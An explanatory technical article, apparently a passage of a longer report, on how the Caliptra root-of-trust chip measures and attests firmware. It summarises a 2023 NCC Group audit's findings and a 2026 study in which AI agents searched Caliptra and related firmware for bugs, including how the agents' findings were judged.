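The order of the checks matters because each one gives the verifier reason to believe the next piece of evidence. The runtime firmware reads PCR3 and puts the value in the DPE certificate. If B were running, it could put a false value there, so the verifier must first establish that A or C is running. The verifier learns this from the runtime alias certificate, which the FMC signs, and it can trust the FMC because ROM measured it.

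The event log lists the measurements in the order the FMC added them. The verifier starts from zero, repeats the hash for each entry and compares the final result with PCR3. The log needs no protection of its own. If someone deletes B from chip 2's log, the remaining entries produce H(H(0 ‖ a) ‖ c), which doesn't match the chip's PCR3.

Someone has to keep a copy of the log outside Caliptra, because the internal copy does not survive a hitless update. CHIPS Alliance advises callers to save it before each update. Without a log, a verifier could try likely sequences of published firmware versions until one reproduces PCR3. If none does, the verifier cannot rule out B.

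B cannot erase the record that it ran, because the FMC extends PCR3 with B's hash before B starts and B cannot clear the locked register. B could add further measurements, but these would not give PCR3 a value that an update directly from A to C could produce. B also cannot pass itself off as C, because the certificate for its alias key contains B's hash. After the update to C, the FMC derives a new key and certifies it without using anything that B controlled.

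The measurements of the SoC's other components have less protection. Caliptra keeps them in ordinary memory, which survives a hitless update so that the new firmware can continue to report them. While B was running, an attacker who exploited its flaw could have replaced the hash of a malicious SoC component with that of a genuine one. C checks that the records it inherits have a valid structure and that the entry for Caliptra's own firmware agrees with the PCRs, and it disables attestation if either check fails. A false hash in an otherwise valid record would pass both checks. If B appears in the log, the verifier should therefore distrust the other components' measurements until the machine has had a cold boot.

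PCR31 holds a second record of the SoC's deposits. A verifier can ask for a signed quote of all 32 PCRs, and Caliptra's hardware hashes the registers with the nonce and signs the result. According to the Hot Chips slides, firmware can request this signature but cannot choose the key or the registers. If B changed the record only in memory, a quote could therefore expose the change. But the ROM and FMC specifications require locks only on PCR0 to PCR3 and mention none for PCR31, so a verifier should not assume that B left PCR31 intact.

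A cold boot resets every PCR. If chip 2 loses power and then starts C, its registers contain no trace of B. An operator who needs a longer history has to collect reports regularly and store them elsewhere.

### Signing for the rest of the chip

The key that signs the nonce comes from the DPE, which also signs for other components of the SoC. When a component requests a signature, the runtime firmware gathers the measurements recorded for that component and for those above it in the chain. It combines them with its own CDI in an HMAC and generates a key pair from the result. It signs the component's data, then erases the private key. The firmware derives the key again for each request, so if a measurement has changed, the new key does not match the old certificate. A signature that matches the certificate therefore shows that the certificate's measurements are still current.

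One important use is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), the standard protocol for devices to answer attestation requests. Suppose a server asks its network card to prove which firmware the card started. The SPDM responder, a program on the card's own processor, receives the request and prepares the answer. It sends the data to be signed to Caliptra through the mailbox, and Caliptra returns a signature. The responder then sends the server the answer, signature and certificate chain.

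An attacker who takes over the responder, like one who takes over Caliptra's own firmware, can get false answers signed but cannot copy the key. The server should therefore check the responder's firmware against the measurements in the certificate before relying on the rest of the answer.

Caliptra limits what each component can request. The signed firmware image specifies one privileged requester, which can have up to eight active DPE contexts (sets of measurements from which the DPE derives keys). All other requesters share a separate limit of 16, so they cannot use up the privileged requester's contexts. The DPE issues finished certificates only to the privileged requester, while the others receive a certificate request that another authority has to sign.

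Parts of the SoC can also restart or update separately. For each component, Caliptra keeps a cumulative measurement and a counter that increases with every restart or update. For example, if a component boots firmware A, restarts once, updates to firmware B and restarts twice more, its counter reaches 4. The verifier's event log lists A at 0 and B at 2, so the verifier can work out the full sequence A, A, B, B, B and check it against the cumulative measurement.

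Because DPE keys depend on this history, an owner can lose access to their own data. Suppose an owner has tied a disk key in a TPM to a DPE key, and the processor then updates its microcode, the low-level code that controls its instructions, from A to B to C without restarting. After a power cycle, the processor boots C directly. The history now contains only C, so the DPE key is different and the TPM does not release the disk key.

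To prevent this, the SoC can request from the DPE, before the power cycle, the public key that a direct boot into C will produce, and then set the TPM to accept that key. The prediction works only for the Caliptra firmware that is running, because one version cannot compute another version's CDI. If new Caliptra firmware is waiting in storage, the SoC must first install it as a hitless update and then request the prediction.

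### What a valid report leaves open

Firmware measured in a valid report can still have flaws. NCC Group found flaws in Caliptra's own ROM and firmware in 2023, and a chip running that code could still have produced a valid report. The verifier needs a list of acceptable hashes from the vendor or owner, and the list has to change when someone finds a new flaw. If C turns out to be defective next month, the operator can use stored reports to find the machines that ran it.

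Caliptra measures firmware when it loads. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in the running code can change what that code does in memory, but the recorded hash stays the same.

The report covers later software only up to the point where one layer starts the next without measuring it. If the SoC's last firmware stage hashes the operating system's boot loader and deposits the result in Caliptra, the verifier can identify the boot loader. If the boot loader starts the operating system without measuring it, Caliptra has no record of which operating system is running or of any program that runs on it. Another component, such as a TPM, may hold measurements of that software, but the verifier has to request a separate report from it.

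## What a 2023 audit and a 2026 automated search found

A verifier depends on reviews of Caliptra's ROM and firmware to learn whether the code contains mistakes. One team reviewed it by hand shortly before version 1.0, and another searched it with AI agents three years later.

### The audit of version 0.9

According to *Public Report* (2023), Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Caliptra 0.9 under SAFE, an Open Compute Project programme of independent security reviews that the firm had helped set up. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) described the results. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM, FMC and runtime firmware between 16 August and 14 September 2023. The review did not cover Caliptra's circuits, though the team consulted the hardware code when needed.

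| Severity | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | |
| High | 2 | A race in firmware verification; a DPE setting that affected other components' keys |
| Medium | 5 | Corrupted DPE records; weak protection against induced faults |
| Low | 6 | A log that could overflow; an unprotected check for outdated firmware |
| Informational | 13 | Misleading comments in the code; outdated build tools |

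NCC Group announced these as 26 vulnerabilities, but the 13 informational findings describe no immediate threat. Eleven of the 26 concern the DPE.

The auditors tested the fixes in the week of 9 October, found one more weakness, and recorded every finding as fixed by 13 October. One fix changed only the documentation. A DPE caller identifies its measurements with a single-use handle that stays valid after a failed command. The Caliptra developers kept this behaviour because the caller would otherwise lose access to its measurements, and the table of findings lists the risk as accepted.

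### The image checked and the image loaded

Caliptra's ROM hashes each part of a firmware image before starting it. In version 0.9, ROM did this with a hash engine that the rest of the SoC could also use. A lock reserved the engine for one user at a time, but ROM checked whether the lock was held and which user held it in two separate steps. A malicious SoC component could exploit the gap between these steps to take over the engine while ROM acted as if it had exclusive use. ROM could then receive the hash of a genuine image and start a different, unsigned one.

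The developers switched ROM to a second hash engine that only Caliptra can use. Kisliakov and colleagues also recommended closing the shared engine to the SoC altogether, but CHIPS Alliance's 1.0 specification still lets the SoC use it to hash its own firmware.

### DPE flaws that mixed up measurements

The DPE arranges its contexts in a tree, and each context's key also depends on the measurements above it. In version 0.9, adding a context could change a setting in its parent, which changed the keys for the parent's other branches. If this happened between Caliptra issuing a certificate and signing the verifier's challenge, the signature would not match the certificate, and an uncompromised chip would fail attestation.

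Another flaw could have produced a false report. When a component deleted a context, the DPE kept references to the empty slot. A new context could later occupy that slot and become the parent of unrelated contexts, and Caliptra would then certify measurements with the wrong ancestry. Kisliakov and colleagues rated this flaw medium because it affected only contexts created after the deletion.

The DPE also took slightly different amounts of time to reject different wrong handles, so an attacker could work out the right one. The attacker could then impersonate other software, but only if it had the same access rights. Finally, one requester could fill all 24 places for contexts and shut out everyone else. The auditors suggested a limit for each requester. The final firmware has limits, but all ordinary requesters share a single limit, so any of them can still shut out the others.

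### Rust, the mailbox and induced faults

The developers wrote Caliptra's firmware in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The auditors praised this choice, saying that in their experience such errors cause most vulnerabilities in embedded systems. The code still contains hundreds of blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its checks. The auditors didn't have time to read them all, so they concentrated on those that outside input could reach. They found one low-severity memory-corruption flaw, in which the log of measurements could overflow into a neighbouring log.

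Kisliakov and colleagues also considered the mailbox's design an effective defence against attackers who change data between a check and its use, an attack to which the shared hash engine was vulnerable. Hardware, rather than firmware, ensures that only one component uses the mailbox at a time, that each step happens in order and that no message exceeds the buffer, and any violation stops the mailbox.

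Protection was less complete against induced faults, which can make the processor skip an instruction or misread a value. Caliptra 0.9 defended against these faults only with software that counted calls to important functions and added random delays. If the processor skipped a call, the count was wrong and Caliptra halted.

Developers had to mark each protected function by hand, and they had missed the check that rejects outdated firmware. Only the ROM used the method. Counting calls also cannot detect a fault that changes a value as the processor reads it, such as the setting that shows whether debugging is open. In October the auditors found that some checks read a value twice with no random delay in between, which made the second reading much less useful.

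The developers repaired the specific gaps, but Kisliakov and colleagues likened adding such defences throughout a large codebase to "playing whack-a-mole" and recommended circuits that detect abnormal voltage or timing. In the 1.0 table of assets and threats, CHIPS Alliance lists "environmental monitoring and protection" as the only mitigation for faults that alter Caliptra's security state or the firmware version numbers in the fuses. The integrator is responsible for physical countermeasures, so two chips with identical Caliptra code may resist these attacks very differently, and a buyer concerned about them needs test results for the particular chip.

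### Who is the real root of measurement?

The auditors also objected to the design. Caliptra 0.9 could not fetch its own firmware and relied on another SoC component to deliver it. Kisliakov and colleagues argued that Caliptra could not verify that component's firmware, and that the component was therefore the real root of measurement for the SoC. They urged the developers to finish an alternative boot mode in which Caliptra reads its firmware directly from flash memory.

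The final 1.0 text addresses part of this by giving the job to the SoC's ROM in the simplest startup order. An attacker who rewrites the flash memory cannot alter that ROM. Caliptra also checks the firmware's signature, so a compromised loader could withhold the firmware but not replace it with unsigned code. If the SoC first starts updatable firmware of its own, its ROM has to deposit the hash before doing so.

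In both cases, however, the SoC's ROM calculates the first hash of the SoC's own firmware. If the ROM has a flaw, or its maker is dishonest, Caliptra will sign a false measurement. CHIPS Alliance lists no mitigation for this threat. Caliptra would have to read and hash the SoC's first firmware itself, so direct access to flash memory alone would not solve the problem.

The auditors' objection therefore holds for the SoC's firmware but not for Caliptra's own. Caliptra's ROM is the root of measurement for Caliptra, and the SoC's ROM is the root for everything else. The chip maker supplies the SoC's ROM and need not publish it, so a public review of Caliptra's code doesn't cover it.

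The optional subsystem in version 2.0 moves much of this work into Caliptra. Another component on the board, typically the server's management controller, sends the firmware to the chip in a fixed order. Caliptra's ROM first checks and measures Caliptra's own firmware. Caliptra then authenticates a signed list covering the SoC's firmware. It also authorizes the firmware for the subsystem's second microcontroller before that firmware can run. The microcontroller then fetches the remaining firmware and has Caliptra authorize each piece.

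Some dependence remains even then, because the microcontroller's ROM may need to adjust clocks or apply corrections stored in fuses before Caliptra's firmware is running. CHIPS Alliance requires the ROM to report those steps to Caliptra. A manufacturer that uses version 2.0 in passive mode keeps the 1.0 arrangement, including its reliance on the SoC's ROM.

### AI agents search the code

In November 2026, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *MJOLNIR*, reported a search of root-of-trust code by AI agents, programs in which a language model reads files and runs tools on its own. Many automated searches look for crashes, but a serious flaw in a root of trust may not cause one. For example, Caliptra may carry out a command correctly for a component that had no right to send it. Mjolnir therefore gives its agents a summary of the project's design and a threat model of at most 90 lines.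 The search runs in stages:

1. One agent studies the project and answers the other agents' questions.
2. A separate agent examines each source file and proposes possible bugs.
3. Another agent merges duplicates, and a sceptical reviewer rejects proposals that the code does not support.
4. For each remaining bug, an agent writes a test that tries to trigger it in the project's own simulator or test system.
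5. An automatic check confirms that the agent changed only test code, and the reviewer examines the result.

The team ran the search three times with each of three models on Caliptra's runtime firmware, about 12,500 lines of code. Three Caliptra maintainers then judged the findings without knowing which model or method had produced them. The team measured precision, the share of judged findings that were real bugs. It also tested two of the models on a larger body of Caliptra firmware with 34 known bugs that maintainers had since fixed.

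| Model | Judged findings in runtime firmware | Real bugs | Precision | Known bugs found, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 (all) | 24 | 100% | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 12 (a random sample) | 10 | 83.3% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 (all) | 3 | 100% | Not tested |

A single agent without Mjolnir's stages reached 66.7 to 78.6 percent precision with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the best of four configurations, the agent found seven of the known bugs with Flash and 12 with Argon. The team left Claude Sonnet 5.5 out of the known-bug test because its training data extend past the dates of some of the fixes.

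The blind judging was less decisive than the percentages make it look. One maintainer judged 138 findings from all the methods compared, and a second judged 56 of them. They agreed on only about half of those 56, no better than chance. The second reviewer cared more about whether an attacker could exploit a bug by itself, while the first also counted missing safeguards. MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disputes themselves and ruled 20 of them real bugs. Mjolnir's result with Flash is 18 out of 18 when the disputed findings are excluded, so its high precision does not come from those rulings, though it does rely on a broad definition of a bug.

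High precision also doesn't show how many bugs a search misses. With Flash, the agents initially found 18 of the 34 known bugs, but Mjolnir's reviewer then wrongly dismissed eight of them. Neither model's final results included any of the seven hardening bugs, such as failing to erase a secret after use. Repeated runs also found different bugs. Across five runs with Flash, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one run.

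### How to read the count of 64

Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs. Of these, 37 were in Caliptra's runtime firmware and nine in the firmware of the 2.x microcontroller. The other 18 were in OpenTitan, an open design for a separate security chip, and OpenPRoT, firmware for chips that check a server's other components. The search found nothing in Caliptra's DPE code, where the 2023 auditors had found the most problems, but the team ran it there only once.

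The number of distinct bugs is lower than 64, because the team counted a bug again each time another run found it. For instance, the 24 findings from the Flash runs cover roughly 16 distinct bugs.

MacDonald and colleagues count as a bug any flaw that lets an attacker's input break a security goal, including keeping the service available, and any missing safeguard that the threat model requires. A bug can count even if it has harmed no one and can't be exploited on its own. They ran their tests on ordinary development computers, not on a chip.

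The authors have close ties to the project. Four of the five did the work while at Google, which co-founded Caliptra, and Lundin's listed affiliation is Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance hosts Mjolnir's code. Insiders know which behaviour is intentional, but they also have an interest in the tool's success. No outside team has yet repeated the judging.

### Which versions the search covered

The 34 known bugs come from firmware release 2.1.0, of March 2026. MacDonald and colleagues do not say which version of the runtime firmware contained the 37 new ones. The new bugs probably come from 2.x code, because the firmware the team describes receives commands over a connection called AXI, which the 2.0 specification uses, while Caliptra 1.0 uses an older one called APB. The team has withheld details of the new bugs until developers can fix them, so outsiders cannot yet check whether older firmware has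 the same bugs.

No finding in the study is tied to version 1.0. Many of the known bugs cannot affect it because they involve later features, such as ML-DSA signatures, keys for self-encrypting drives and updates for the second microcontroller. Others concern functions that 1.0 also has. In release 2.1.0, for example, the command that adds measurements to a PCR did not stop ordinary callers from adding to PCR31, which Caliptra reserves for the SoC's deposits. It is unclear whether 1.0 firmware has the same gap, so owners of 1.0 hardware should ask their vendor.

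MacDonald and colleagues classify three of the 34 known bugs as the same general kind as the 2023 race, in which data can change after it is checked but before it is used. One of the three made it possible to bypass secure boot in the 2.x subsystem. Another known bug, the only one officially rated high severity, let firmware for the second microcontroller avoid authentication. Caliptra's larger role in version 2.0 reduces its reliance on the SoC's ROM but also gives attackers more code to target.

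### Which flaws a vendor can repair

How much a bug matters depends partly on whether a vendor can still repair the part of the chip that contains it.

| Location | Repair for a chip already in use | Example from the 2023 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime firmware | A signed update, without restarting the machine | The DPE flaws |
| FMC | A signed update and a cold boot | An inaccurate check of memory addresses |
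| ROM | None; only newly made chips can contain the correction | The race in firmware verification |
| Circuits | None; only chips made from a corrected design | A lock whose state and owner ROM could not read in one step |

Software can sometimes avoid a faulty circuit, as the ROM did when the developers switched it to the private hash engine. They could do this because the ROM could still be changed. Any chips already built with version 0.9 would have kept the race condition permanently, and a flaw at this level undermines the signature check on every later firmware update. An operator could only limit access to the affected machines or replace them.

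Finding those machines would require the vendor's help because Caliptra's measurements do not cover its ROM. This matters in practice for version 2.x because at least eight of the 34 known bugs involve ROM code, and the 2026 fixes came too late for any chips that already contain that code.

Caliptra's circuits received the least scrutiny in these two examinations. Kisliakov and colleagues briefly read the part that handles elliptic-curve signatures and found none of the common errors they looked for. MacDonald and colleagues searched OpenTitan's circuit designs rather than Caliptra's, and maintainers confirmed five bugs there.
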